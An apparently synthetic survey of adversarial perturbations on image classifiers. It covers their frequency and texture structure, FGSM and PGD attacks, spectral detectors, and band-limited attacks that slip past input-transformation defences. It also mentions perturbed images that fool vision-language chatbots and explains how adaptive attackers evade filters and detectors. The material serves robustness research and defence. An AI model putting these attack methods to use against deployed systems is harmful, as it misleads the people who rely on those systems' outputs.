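# The frequency and texture structure of adversarial perturbations, and whether destroying it stops attacks

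## Adversarial perturbations, image frequencies and texture

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. The input is usually an image, and the change is often too faint for a person to notice. The best-known example is a photograph of a panda in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). They changed each pixel value by roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, and GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, labelled the result a gibbon. Far larger models still fail this way. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) includes a perturbed panda that GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chatbots that accept images, describe as a dog.

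Perturbations can look like static, but their energy follows patterns across the coarse and fine detail of the image, and many of them resemble textures. This suggests a defence that takes little computation. Every input is compressed, blurred or denoised before it reaches the model, in the hope of destroying the pattern while preserving the picture. Researchers call such a step an input transformation. Its reported success ranges from nearly complete to nil, depending largely on what the attacker knew.

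### Budgets, gradient steps and adversarial training

"Small" needs a definition. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give the usual one: for a natural input $x$ and a distance $\mathcal{D}$, a changed input $x'$ is an adversarial example if $\mathcal{D}(x,x') \le \epsilon$ and the model misclassifies $x'$. The number $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. Writing $\delta = x' - x$ for the perturbation, the two common distances are

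$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

An l-infinity budget caps the change to each pixel value but lets the attacker change all of them. An l2 budget caps the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, which the attacker can concentrate in a few pixels or spread across many. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 by 32 colour images in ten classes, the usual budgets are 8/255 for l-infinity and 0.5 for l2, with pixel values from 0 to 1. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust models on the public leaderboard RobustBench under the l-infinity budget and 20 under the l2 budget.

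The two budgets are not interchangeable. A CIFAR-10 image holds 3,072 values, so changing each by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an l2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the usual l2 limit. Carlini and colleagues concede that neither budget matches real threats closely, but argue that a model that fails under these narrow limits will almost certainly fail under realistic ones too.

To find a perturbation, an attacker with access to the model computes the gradient of its loss (a number that grows as the answer gets worse) with respect to the pixels. The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, takes one step:

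$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters and $y$ is the correct label. The sign function keeps only whether each gradient entry is positive or negative, so every pixel value moves up or down by exactly $\epsilon$. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer $t$ instead subtracts the gradient sign for $t$. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) presents this variant alongside the original.

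Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain why such tiny steps matter. Its output is a weighted sum $w^\top x$ of its inputs. If there are $n$ inputs and the weights have average magnitude $m$, a perturbation that changes each input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by $\epsilon m n$. This shift grows with the number of inputs, even though each input still changes by only $\epsilon$. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, so its expected effect is zero. When the weights have equal magnitude, its typical effect is only $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$, so on a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels the aligned perturbation moves the output about 390 times as far. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way.

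Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats the step and pulls the result back within the budget each time:

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{(k)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{(k)}, y)\big)\Big).$$

The set $\mathcal{S}$ contains the allowed perturbations, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ is the projection. For an l-infinity budget, the projection clips each pixel value to within $\epsilon$ of its original. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended in many places but at very similar losses. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, and PGD became the standard attack. Leaderboards now tend to use AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks that needs no tuning. Researchers report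 results as an attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker gets the intended failure, or as robust accuracy, the share that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget.

Adversarial training turns the attack into a training method. At each step the trainer perturbs the current batch of images against the current model, then updates the model to classify the perturbed images correctly. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a nested problem, in which the attacker maximises the loss and the trainer minimises the result:

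$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

Goodfellow and colleagues used an early version of adversarial training on handwritten digits to cut the error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86% or more. A model from Mądry's group kept 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against the group's strongest attacks. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists reduced accuracy among the limitations of adversarial training. The method also changes the model, whereas an input transformation can be placed in front of a model that someone else trained.

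### Spatial frequency

Spatial frequency measures how quickly brightness changes across an image. A photograph of a cloudless evening sky consists mostly of low frequencies, because its brightness changes gradually from one edge to the other. A close-up of herringbone cloth has strong high frequencies, because its brightness swings between light and dark every few pixels. Most images contain both low and high frequencies.

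The discrete cosine transform, or DCT, makes the mixture explicit. Take an 8 by 8 block of a grey image, which is 64 brightness values $x(i,j)$. The DCT replaces them with 64 coefficients, each giving the strength of one fixed cosine pattern:

$$C(u,v) = a_u a_v \sum_{i=0}^{7}\sum_{j=0}^{7} x(i,j)\cos\frac{(2i+1)u\pi}{16}\cos\frac{(2j+1)v\pi}{16},$$

with $a_0 = \sqrt{1/8}$ and $a_u = 1/2$ otherwise. $C(0,0)$ records the block's average brightness, and larger $u$ and $v$ belong to finer patterns. This is a change of basis, like describing the same position on a map with a rotated grid. Adding up the 64 patterns, each multiplied by its coefficient, gives back the original block exactly. Information disappears only if someone alters the coefficients in between, as JPEG compression does when it rounds them.

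With this scaling, the squares of a block's coefficients add up to the same total as the squares of its pixel values. This total is the block's energy, so we can calculate the share of a perturbation's energy at each frequency. An l2 budget is therefore the same size in pixels as in coefficients, but an l-infinity budget is not, because a change to a single coefficient spreads over all 64 pixels.

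The Fourier transform similarly breaks an image into waves, each of which runs across the whole image. Each wave has an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall.

Natural images hold most of their energy in low frequencies. Power falls roughly as $1/f^2$ (*NFIG*, 2025), so doubling the frequency leaves about a quarter of the power in each wave. In an image 224 pixels wide, this puts over half of the energy (excluding average brightness) below 14 cycles per image, a range that contains only about one in eighty of the frequency coefficients. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* that "high" and "low" are therefore relative terms. Gaussian noise, for example, spreads its energy evenly over all frequencies but is high-frequency compared with a photograph.

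### Texture

A texture, such as gravel or knitted wool, is a local pattern whose statistics repeat across a region, regardless of the object's outline. *A Parametric Texture Model based on Joint Statistics of Complex Wavelet Coefficients* (Portilla and Simoncelli, 2000) describes textures as spatially homogeneous images made of repeated elements, often with some randomness in their position, size, colour or orientation.

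Texture is distinct from frequency, though vision scientists once came close to equating the two. Béla Julesz, who pioneered the statistical study of texture, proposed that people cannot tell two textures apart at a glance if their pairwise pixel statistics agree. *A survey of exemplar-based texture synthesis* (2017) points out that, if this were true, two textures with the same Fourier amplitudes but different phases should look alike. Julesz and his collaborators later refuted the proposal by constructing textures that agreed even in their three-pixel statistics but looked plainly different.

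A sharp edge forms only where the phases of many waves line up. Shuffling the phases while keeping every amplitude turns the edge into cloudy noise with the same spectrum. *Sensitivity to naturalistic texture relies primarily on high spatial frequencies* (Lieber, Lee and colleagues, 2023) used photographs of five textures to synthesise new textures, along with noise that matched them in power at each spatial frequency. Three observers saw three images in quick succession, each for a fifth of a second, and judged whether the middle one belonged with the first or the last. They could tell texture from matched noise, so texture is more than the power at each frequency. Blurring made the task harder, so a filter that removes high frequencies also removes much of the texture.

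Neural networks also respond to more than the frequency spectrum of an image. Yin and colleagues trained a classifier on images with added random noise that had the same average spectrum as an artificial fog effect. This training lowered accuracy under the heaviest fog from 74% to 46%, although it should have prepared the model for fog if only the spectrum mattered. The claims that perturbations are high-frequency and that they resemble textures therefore need separate evidence.

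### What the attacker knows

The weakest attacker considered in this literature has no access to the target model, so they compute a perturbation on another model and rely on it to transfer, which it often does. *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) calls this a black-box attack. It calls an attack gray-box when the attacker has the target model's architecture and parameters but does not know that its inputs are transformed first. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) calls an attacker who does not know about a defence a zero-knowledge adversary. The strongest attacker knows both the model and the defence. If the defence is randomized, they know the probabilities but not the particular draw.

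Authors label attackers' knowledge differently. NIST uses "gray-box" for a range of partial knowledge, including an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters. The terms "unaware" and "adaptive" are clearer. An unaware attacker builds the perturbation without accounting for the transformation, whether or not they know the model. An adaptive attacker optimises the perturbation against the transformation and the model together.

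Results depend heavily on whether the attack takes the defence into account. Guo and colleagues reported that their best defence eliminated 90% of strong transfer attacks and 60% of attacks by someone who knew the model but not the defence. A few months later, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tested the same family of transformations with attacks designed to get around them, and reduced accuracy on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, to 0%.

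Carlini and colleagues conclude from cases like this one that withstanding an attacker who is unaware of the defence is only a bare minimum, because security engineers assume that the enemy knows the system (Kerckhoffs' principle). That seems right for judging security, but tests with unaware attackers are still scientifically useful because they show what ordinary perturbations consist of and how much damage those perturbations survive.

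### The hypothesis in two parts

Guo and colleagues motivated their defences by observing that adversarial perturbations "have a particular structure", and then asked whether altering that structure undoes the attack. The idea has two parts:

1. Perturbations have a structure that clean images lack.
2. Removing that structure restores the right answer.

Evidence that adversarial perturbations have a distinctive frequency structure is easily mistaken for evidence that destroying this structure stops attacks. An invented example shows how the first part of this hypothesis can hold without the second. Suppose a linear classifier gives a clean image a score of 1.0, with 0.4 from the image's low frequencies and 0.6 from its high frequencies. Any positive score means the right answer. An attacker with an l2 budget adds the most damaging perturbation available, which lowers the score by 2.0, to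 −1.0. Three quarters of the perturbation's energy lies in the high frequencies, and because the classifier is linear, three quarters of the drop in score comes from them too. The first part of the hypothesis holds here, since most of the perturbation's energy is in frequencies where natural images have little.

Filtering out all the high frequencies removes 1.5 of the damage, but also the 0.6 that the image's own fine detail contributed. That leaves 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so the answer is still wrong. If the low frequencies of the clean image had contributed 0.6 instead of 0.4, the same filter would have restored the correct answer. Whether filtering works therefore depends on the clean image as well as the perturbation's structure.

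Real classifiers depend on the detail that such a filter discards. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet models on images that kept only their high frequencies. These images were so faint that a person could barely make anything out, but accuracy still reached 50%. Models given only low frequencies, which look like blobs of colour, exceeded 30%.

In the invented example, an adaptive attacker who knows about the filter does better still by putting the whole perturbation budget into low frequencies, so the filter has nothing to remove. A perturbation's effect on a linear model grows with its length, not its energy, so this one lowers the filtered score by 1.0, to −0.6, whereas the original perturbation lowered it by 0.5.

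Defences may also fail to remove perturbations completely in practice. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) mapped, location by location, how purifiers (transformations that try to clean attacked images) respond to perturbations. Relatively few regions returned to their original state. In many more, the purifier smoothed the perturbation into a consistent change in one direction, which weakened it without restoring the clean image.

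## Measurements of where perturbations lie in the frequency spectrum

To measure which frequencies a perturbation occupies, a researcher attacks many images, subtracts each clean image from its attacked version, applies a Fourier transform or DCT to the difference, and averages the results. With $N$ attacked images and $\mathcal{F}$ for the Fourier transform, the average amplitude at frequency $(u,v)$ is

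$$\bar{A}(u,v) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big|\mathcal{F}(x'_n - x_n)(u,v)\big|.$$

The absolute value comes before the averaging because the waves in different perturbations have different phases and would otherwise mostly cancel.

In 2019, Yin and colleagues measured the frequency spectrum of adversarial perturbations on CIFAR-10. They ran PGD on every test image and averaged the perturbation spectra over the images that the model then misclassified. Perturbations against a normally trained network had about the same amplitude at every frequency. When the network was adversarially trained, the perturbations shifted to low frequencies, and their spectrum resembled that of natural images.

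Like Gaussian noise, a perturbation with a flat spectrum is "high-frequency" only relative to natural images. Suppose an image's amplitude falls as $1/f$ (and its power therefore as $1/f^2$), while the perturbation's amplitude stays constant. The ratio of the perturbation's amplitude to the image's is then proportional to $f$, so it is 16 times larger at 64 cycles per image than at 4. CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide, which limits them to 16 cycles per image along each axis, but the ratio still grows 16-fold between 1 cycle and 16. The same perturbation therefore shows no preference for any frequency when its spectrum is plotted alone, but a steep rise when that spectrum is divided by the clean image's.

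The shape of a plot of energy against frequency also depends on whether researchers sum or average the energy at each frequency. To turn a two-dimensional spectrum into a curve, they group the coefficients into rings of equal frequency, and the outer rings contain more coefficients. Each octave (a range whose top frequency is double its bottom one) has four times as many as the octave below. If a perturbation to an image 224 pixels wide has equal energy in every coefficient, about 59% of its energy is between 56 and 112 cycles per image, and less than 0.1% is below 3.5. Its curve rises steeply when researchers sum the energy in each ring, but is level when they average it.

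### The dataset and the model's training

Findings from CIFAR-10 turned out not to generalize well to other images. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) compared what they call perturbation gradients on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and TinyImageNet, a smaller collection of 64 by 64 images. During a PGD attack, they took the derivative of the model's largest output score with respect to each value of the perturbation, applied the DCT, and averaged over the validation set. A large coefficient means a small change at that frequency changes the score a lot.

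For a normally trained ResNet-18, a common image classifier, the gradients on CIFAR-10 leaned towards high frequencies, and adversarial training moved them lower. On ImageNet and TinyImageNet, the normally trained model's gradients already lay in the low to middle frequencies, and adversarial training concentrated them there further. The pattern held with VGG-16 and with l2 attacks. It also held for models trained on shrunken copies of the ImageNet and TinyImageNet pictures, so the number of pixels does not explain the difference between datasets. Maiya and colleagues concluded that experiments centred on CIFAR-10 had led to the belief that adversarial perturbations are high-frequency.

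Under an l-infinity budget, PGD builds the perturbation from the sign of the gradient, and taking the sign adds high frequencies. If the gradient is a single sine wave with 5 cycles across the image, its sign is a square wave with about 81% of its energy at 5 cycles and the rest at 15, 25 and higher odd multiples of 5. Maiya and colleagues note this leakage. They also displayed their gradient maps with histogram equalisation, which keeps the order of the values but stretches the differences between them, so the maps show which frequencies matter more but not by how much. Yin's flat spectrum for CIFAR-10 is therefore compatible with Maiya's map, which leans towards high frequencies.

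Where perturbations lie in the frequency spectrum depends on the model as well as the dataset. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness*, trained three versions of ResNet-18 on each dataset: one normally, one adversarially, and one on images with high frequencies removed by a low-pass filter. They then attacked 2,000 test images with 20 steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255 and averaged the spectra.

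Perturbations against the model trained on filtered images were more concentrated in low frequencies than those against the normal model. On CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, their spectra had a square outline, like the block of frequencies the filter had kept, so the perturbations seem to have stayed largely within the range the model had learned to use. The filter could affect PGD only through the model's gradients, so this is good evidence that a model's frequency bias shapes the perturbations against it.

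Huang, Lin and colleagues also split finished perturbations into low and high frequencies and added each part to the clean images separately. On CIFAR-10 the high-frequency part damaged the normal model more than a low-frequency part of the same bandwidth, but on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet the low-frequency part did more damage. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes instead of ten, but its images are the same size as CIFAR-10's, so image size cannot explain this reversal either.

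Low-frequency perturbations do not show that a model is robust. On CIFAR-10, attacks on both the model trained on filtered images and the adversarially trained model leaned towards low frequencies. The model trained on filtered images classified 92.03% of clean images correctly but only 0.05% of attacked ones, while the adversarially trained model classified 81.98% of clean images and 51.69% of attacked ones correctly.

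Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, found a similar gap between spectrum and robustness on ImageNet. Training networks to match recorded activity in the human visual cortex makes them somewhat harder to attack. They tested seven such networks, each matched to a different cortical region, and four controls. They attacked each network with PGD at 4/255, calculated the share of the perturbation's power in each octave, and compared these shares with the network's robustness. The table gives the rank correlations they reported as significant.

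| Frequency band (cycles per image) | Correlation of power share with robustness |
|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7 to 14 | −0.67 |
| 28 to 56 | 0.98 |
| 56 to 112 | −0.81 |

The sign alternates, so greater robustness does not simply go with lower-frequency perturbations. The evidence is weakest for the 7 to 14 band (p = 0.033), and because several octaves were tested, one result at that level could be due to chance. In all eleven networks, power was low at low frequencies and rose towards high ones. If the curve is a sum over orientations, as Shao and colleagues describe it in their results, part of that rise comes from the growing number of coefficients. This does not affect comparisons between networks within one band. The profiles barely changed when the attack used a budget of 3/255 or 5/255, an l2 version of PGD, or FGSM.

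Shao and colleagues tested whether training a network to rely on particular frequencies would make it more robust, as the correlations suggested. They replaced 30% or 50% of the training images with copies in which they had scrambled the phases outside a chosen band, leaving usable structure only in that band. Training networks to rely on the 28 to 56 band did not make them more robust, and sometimes made them less so, despite the correlation of 0.98. Training them to rely on low frequencies made them only modestly more robust, even though it changed their frequency profiles far more than matching the cortex had. The shift in spectrum is therefore more likely a by-product of whatever made the cortex-matched networks robust than the main cause.

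### Convolutional networks, transformers and diffusion features

Most of these measurements used convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Vision transformers divide the image into patches and combine information across all of them. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the two families on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*. They passed clean and attacked images through a low-pass filter, raised its cutoff frequency step by step, and recorded accuracy on both sets.

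For normally trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, accuracy was almost the same on clean and attacked images when a low-pass filter kept only the lowest frequencies. As the filter let in higher frequencies, accuracy on attacked images rose to about 40%, then fell to zero as the rest of the perturbation passed through. For transformers, accuracy on clean and attacked images already differed by 10 to 20 percentage points at low frequencies. This difference between the two architectures appeared with FGSM, PGD, AutoAttack and the Carlini–Wagner attack (which searches for a small l2 perturbation). Chen and colleagues concluded that attacks on convolutional networks work through middle and high frequencies, and attacks on transformers through low and middle ones.

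The conclusion about convolutional networks needs some care, because a heavy low-pass filter also removes most of the image. In the 2023 experiments by Huang, Lin and colleagues, a normally trained ResNet-18 given only the central 8 by 8 block of frequencies from clean CIFAR-10 images was right 17.93% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. An attack cannot lower accuracy much further when the model already misclassifies most of the filtered clean images.

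A second experiment by Chen and colleagues avoids the problem by keeping the picture complete. They combined the low frequencies of an attacked image with the high frequencies of its clean original, and vice versa. The attack's effect came mostly from the middle and high frequencies in a normally trained ResNet-18, and from the low and middle frequencies in an adversarially trained one. This supports the claim about convolutional networks, but they ran the swap only on ResNet-18, so the contrast with transformers depends on the filtering experiment.

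*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) ran 20-step PGD and averaged the Fourier magnitudes of the perturbations over images and colour channels. Perturbations against a normally trained ImageNet ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, had less high-frequency content than those against a normally trained CIFAR-10 model, but more middle-frequency content than those against the two other ImageNet models in the comparison. This fits Chen's account of transformers and Maiya's account of ImageNet equally well, because both the architecture and the dataset differed from the CIFAR-10 model's.

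The same paper measured perturbations that attack classifiers built on diffusion models, which learn to generate images by removing noise. Huang, Chen and Lin froze a diffusion model, trained a linear classifier on its internal activations, and attacked the two together. On CIFAR-10, the perturbations had little high-frequency content and resembled those against an adversarially trained model. Huang, Chen and Lin scaled each spectrum to run from 0 to 1, so the plots show the spectra's shapes but not the perturbations' strength. The diffusion-based classifier resisted attacks with small perturbation budgets better than a normally trained classifier, but was not competitive with adversarial training.

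The lean toward low frequencies depends on what the network learns to do with the noisy images, not only on the noise. Huang, Chen and Lin trained an ordinary classifier using the same kind of network and the same noisy images, and it reached comparable accuracy. When they used this classifier's features to guide the training of a robust model, the model's sensitivity to middle and high frequencies increased.

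Large models trained on captioned images are also sensitive beyond the low frequencies. In *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied CLIP, which learns to match images with text. They computed how strongly its loss responds to a change in the amplitude of each Fourier coefficient and found large responses well into the middle and high frequencies. Like Maiya's gradients, this measures the model's sensitivity, not the perturbation's energy, but it gives an attacker a reason to put energy into those frequencies. The paper also reports the same pattern in other large vision-language models.

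### Damage relative to the clean image

One recent result seems to support the simple high-frequency account even on ImageNet, where Maiya had found perturbations at low to middle frequencies. In *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain*, Pei, Ma and colleagues (2025) attacked 512 ImageNet images with PGD and AutoAttack at several perturbation budgets, using five architectures, including a vision transformer. In all five, the damage to both the amplitudes and the phases of the image's waves tended to grow with frequency.

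The definition of damage resolves most of the conflict. For amplitude, Pei and colleagues averaged the absolute percentage change,

$$\mathbb{E}\left|\frac{|\mathcal{F}(x')(u,v)| - |\mathcal{F}(x)(u,v)|}{|\mathcal{F}(x)(u,v)|}\right|,$$

which divides by the clean image's own amplitude. That amplitude is small at high frequencies, so even a weak perturbation there counts as heavy damage. Suppose the image's amplitude falls as $1/f$ and the perturbation's as $1/\sqrt{f}$. Between 4 and 64 cycles the perturbation drops to a quarter of its strength, but the image drops to a sixteenth, so the relative damage grows fourfold. The perturbation is strongest at low frequencies, as Maiya's gradients would suggest, and the damage still rises with frequency, as Pei found.

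For phase, Pei and colleagues used the plain difference in angle without dividing by anything. The clean amplitude comes in all the same. Adding a wave that is $r$ times as strong as the image's wave, at an angle $\varphi$ to it, turns the phase by

$$\Delta\theta = \arctan\frac{r\sin\varphi}{1 + r\cos\varphi}$$

when $r$ is below 1. They derive this expression for random noise, but it applies to any added wave. If the perturbation has a tenth of the image's strength at some frequency, it can turn the phase by at most about 6 degrees, and at half the strength by at most 30. Once it is stronger than the image's wave, it can turn the phase by any amount. Both of Pei's curves therefore depend on the ratio of perturbation to image.

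Random noise would also produce rising damage curves, because its spectrum is flat and its ratio to the image therefore rises with frequency. This limits what the curves show about adversarial perturbations in particular. The measurement does show that the low frequencies of an attacked image remain close to those of the original, which is why Pei's purification method relies on them.

### How the attack's construction changes the spectrum

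All of these spectra come from particular attacks, usually PGD. Yin and colleagues warned that the statistics of adversarial perturbations are not a well-defined object of study, because they depend on how the attacker builds the perturbation. Later attacks support this, including some designed to transfer between models rather than to get past a filter.

*Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) describes an attack that changes an image's compressed representation inside a generative model and then decodes the result into pixels. The decoder tends to produce smooth, structured changes, so the perturbations concentrate near zero frequency. Two attacks that work directly on pixels, measured in the same way, spread their energy to higher frequencies. *TESSER* (2025) stays closer to the usual method but penalises rough perturbations, which lowers the share of the spectrum outside a central low-frequency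 region to about 45–47%. This share is calculated from a log-magnitude spectrum, which compresses the difference between strong and weak waves, so it can't be compared with shares of ordinary energy.

An attacker can also change an image's frequency spectrum directly. *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models* (2025) describes attacks that use gradient descent to adjust an image's Fourier magnitudes, Fourier phases, pixels, or a combination of these.

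Perturbations made for other purposes also differ in their spectra. Artists use Glaze and Nightshade to alter their pictures before publishing them, to mislead image generators that later train on them. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) found that Glaze raises the spectrum smoothly across frequencies, while Nightshade adds more at low frequencies and has a sharper high-frequency tail. Applying Glaze after Nightshade softened that tail. In every case the added energy followed the orientations that were already dominant in the picture, so the perturbation's spectrum depends on the picture as well as the tool.

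An average PGD spectrum shows which frequencies one attack used most against one model and dataset. Perturbations in a band with little energy may still work, since other bands may just have been more efficient for PGD to use.

### Detectors based on the spectrum

A detector can work without a general law about perturbations, as long as the attacks it meets leave a recognisable trace. *SpectralDefense* (2021) tested this idea on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) describes the method, which applies the Fourier transform and passes the result to a simple classifier, either logistic regression or a random forest, that labels the input as clean or attacked. One version of the detector uses only the image, and another uses the feature maps, which are the intermediate outputs of the network under attack.

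*SpectralDefense* could detect FGSM, PGD and BIM, an iterated form of FGSM, from the image's Fourier magnitudes alone. These magnitudes were not enough to detect DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which search for the smallest perturbation that succeeds instead of working within a fixed limit on its size. Detecting them required the Fourier phases of feature maps from several layers. The change in the attacker's objective was enough to defeat the simplest version of the detector, even though neither attack was designed to evade spectral detection.

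*Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (2021) reports detecting AutoAttack perturbations with high accuracy from Fourier magnitudes alone. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* used the same kind of detector to gauge how large RobustBench's perturbations are. Newer detectors combine the spectrum with other features. *FeatureLens* (2025) uses 51 features, which include the relative energy in low, middle and high bands and measurements of edges, gradients and texture.

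Nie and colleagues measure how the model responds to a filter instead of measuring the perturbation's energy. Their detector compares CLIP's embedding of an image (the list of numbers that represents it) before and after a low-pass filter, and flags the image if the two differ too much. In a test on 1,000 ImageNet images, the embeddings of clean images and of images with added Gaussian noise stayed stable as the filter removed more detail. The embeddings of attacked images changed abruptly, even at a budget of 1/255. This separates adversarial perturbations from random noise, which a measure of relative damage like Pei's would not do.

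*SpectralDefense* leaves open whether such detectors can withstand an adaptive attacker, so its detection rates apply only to attackers unaware of the detector. The record of other detectors is discouraging, as Carlini and Wagner got past ten of them in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. Yin and colleagues attributed the many false claims of detection to the attacker's freedom to choose how to build the perturbation. An attacker who knew about a spectral detector could add its score to the loss and lower both together, much as *TESSER* already penalises roughness.

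On CLIP, Nie and colleagues found that the gradient that strengthens the attack consistently conflicts with the gradient that would keep the perturbation in low frequencies. An attacker who tries to evade a defense by staying in low frequencies would therefore probably need a larger perturbation budget for the same effect, at least against CLIP.

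## Experiments that confine the attack to one frequency band

Researchers can test whether an attack needs particular frequencies by confining the perturbation to one band and measuring how often the attack still works. This leaves the clean image intact, whereas filtering the input also removes part of the image. Maiya and colleagues point out that experiments that block high frequencies have no usable low-frequency equivalent, because a filter that blocks low frequencies destroys most of the picture along with the perturbation.

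To confine a perturbation $\delta$, the attacker computes its DCT, sets every coefficient outside the chosen band to zero, and transforms back:

$$\delta_{\text{band}} = D^{-1}\big(M \odot D(\delta)\big).$$

$D$ is the DCT, $M$ is a grid with ones inside the band and zeros outside it, and $\odot$ multiplies two grids entry by entry. The attacker runs PGD or a similar attack on the loss $L(x + \delta_{\text{band}}, y)$. Because the gradient passes through the mask, the attack searches for the most damaging perturbation within the band. Filtering a finished perturbation is a weaker test because it only measures the damage done by the part of that perturbation inside the band.

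*Frame the adversary* (2026) presents masked PGD as the general form of frequency-based attacks, whether they use the DCT, the Fourier transform or wavelets. It also notes that these attacks have no theoretical justification for their design, so the case for any particular band has to come from experiments.

### Four masks of equal size

By 2019 several low-frequency attacks had done well, but nobody knew whether this was due to the low frequencies themselves or whether any smaller search space would have helped. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (Sharma, Ding and Brubaker, 2019) separated the two explanations by comparing four kinds of mask that kept equal numbers of frequency coefficients. One kept the lowest frequencies, one a middle band, one the highest, and one a random selection of rows and columns, with results averaged over three draws. The ImageNet images were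 299 pixels wide. The masks ranged from 32 by 32 coefficients to 256 by 256, and a 128 by 128 mask kept 18.3% of the total.

The names of these bands can mislead. A DCT pattern with index $k$ completes $k/2$ cycles across the image, so the low mask of 128 by 128 coefficients reaches about 64 cycles per image. It includes the whole 28-to-56-cycle band where Shao and colleagues found their strongest correlation with robustness. The middle mask is in the middle by number of coefficients. Most coefficients belong to high frequencies, so at this size the mask covers only about 95 to 115 cycles out of a maximum of 150.

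Sharma and colleagues attacked 1,000 images using a version of PGD with momentum that had won the attack track of a NeurIPS 2017 competition. They limited the perturbation to 16/255 and used either one or ten steps when any wrong answer would do. When they aimed for a particular wrong answer, they raised the limit to 32/255 and used ten steps. The models they attacked included NASNet, which was trained normally, and an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet that was part of all four top defences in the competition.

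Each of those defences also placed a preprocessor in front of its classifiers, and Sharma and colleagues put each preprocessor in front of the adversarially trained model:

- a denoiser trained to keep the classifier's outputs the same as on the clean image;
- random resizing and padding;
- a mixture of shears, shifts, zooms and rotations;
- median smoothing, which replaces each pixel value with the median of its neighbourhood.

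The low mask beat the other three masks in every setting, so a smaller search space alone does not explain the success of low-frequency attacks. Blurring the perturbation, or shrinking and then enlarging it, gave the same pattern as the low mask.

The low mask also beat an unconstrained attack, but only against some targets. Against the adversarially trained model, it did better in the one-step attack and in the ten-step targeted attack. In the ten-step untargeted attack, where any wrong answer counts, the unconstrained attack already succeeded consistently and the mask brought no gain. Against NASNet, the low mask did worse than no mask. It also failed to improve transfer from one normally trained model to another.

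The clearest result was that low-frequency perturbations got past the preprocessors almost as if the preprocessors were absent, and beat unconstrained perturbations by wide margins. Sharma and colleagues had built the perturbations against the adversarially trained model alone, without taking the preprocessors into account. Low-frequency attacks succeeded equally often with and without the denoiser that had won the competition. When the perturbations came from other models, the low-frequency mask again helped against the defended models, but targeted attacks still did not transfer.

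These preprocessors do not all remove high frequencies, so filtering alone cannot explain the result. Part of the explanation is probably that a small shift changes a long wave less than a short one. A shift of two pixels inverts a wave with a period of four pixels, but moves a wave with a period of 40 pixels by only a twentieth of a cycle. Slight resizing or rotation would therefore disrupt a fine pattern but leave a coarse one nearly aligned with the features it was built to disturb.

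The advantage disappeared on CIFAR-10. Sharma and colleagues attacked the adversarially trained model from Mądry's group with ten steps at 8/255, restricting the perturbation to fewer and fewer low frequencies. The table gives attack success rates in percent. The model misclassifies 12.9% of clean images.

| Coefficients kept | Built on the target itself | Transferred from another adversarially trained model | Transferred from a normally trained model |
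|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 (all) | 54.6 | 38.1 | 14.4 |
| 24 × 24 | 48.1 | 33.1 | 14.4 |
| 16 × 16 | 46.4 | 28.8 | 14.4 |
| 8 × 8 | 37.0 | 25.4 | 14.4 |
| 4 × 4 | 26.5 | 20.0 | 14.0 |

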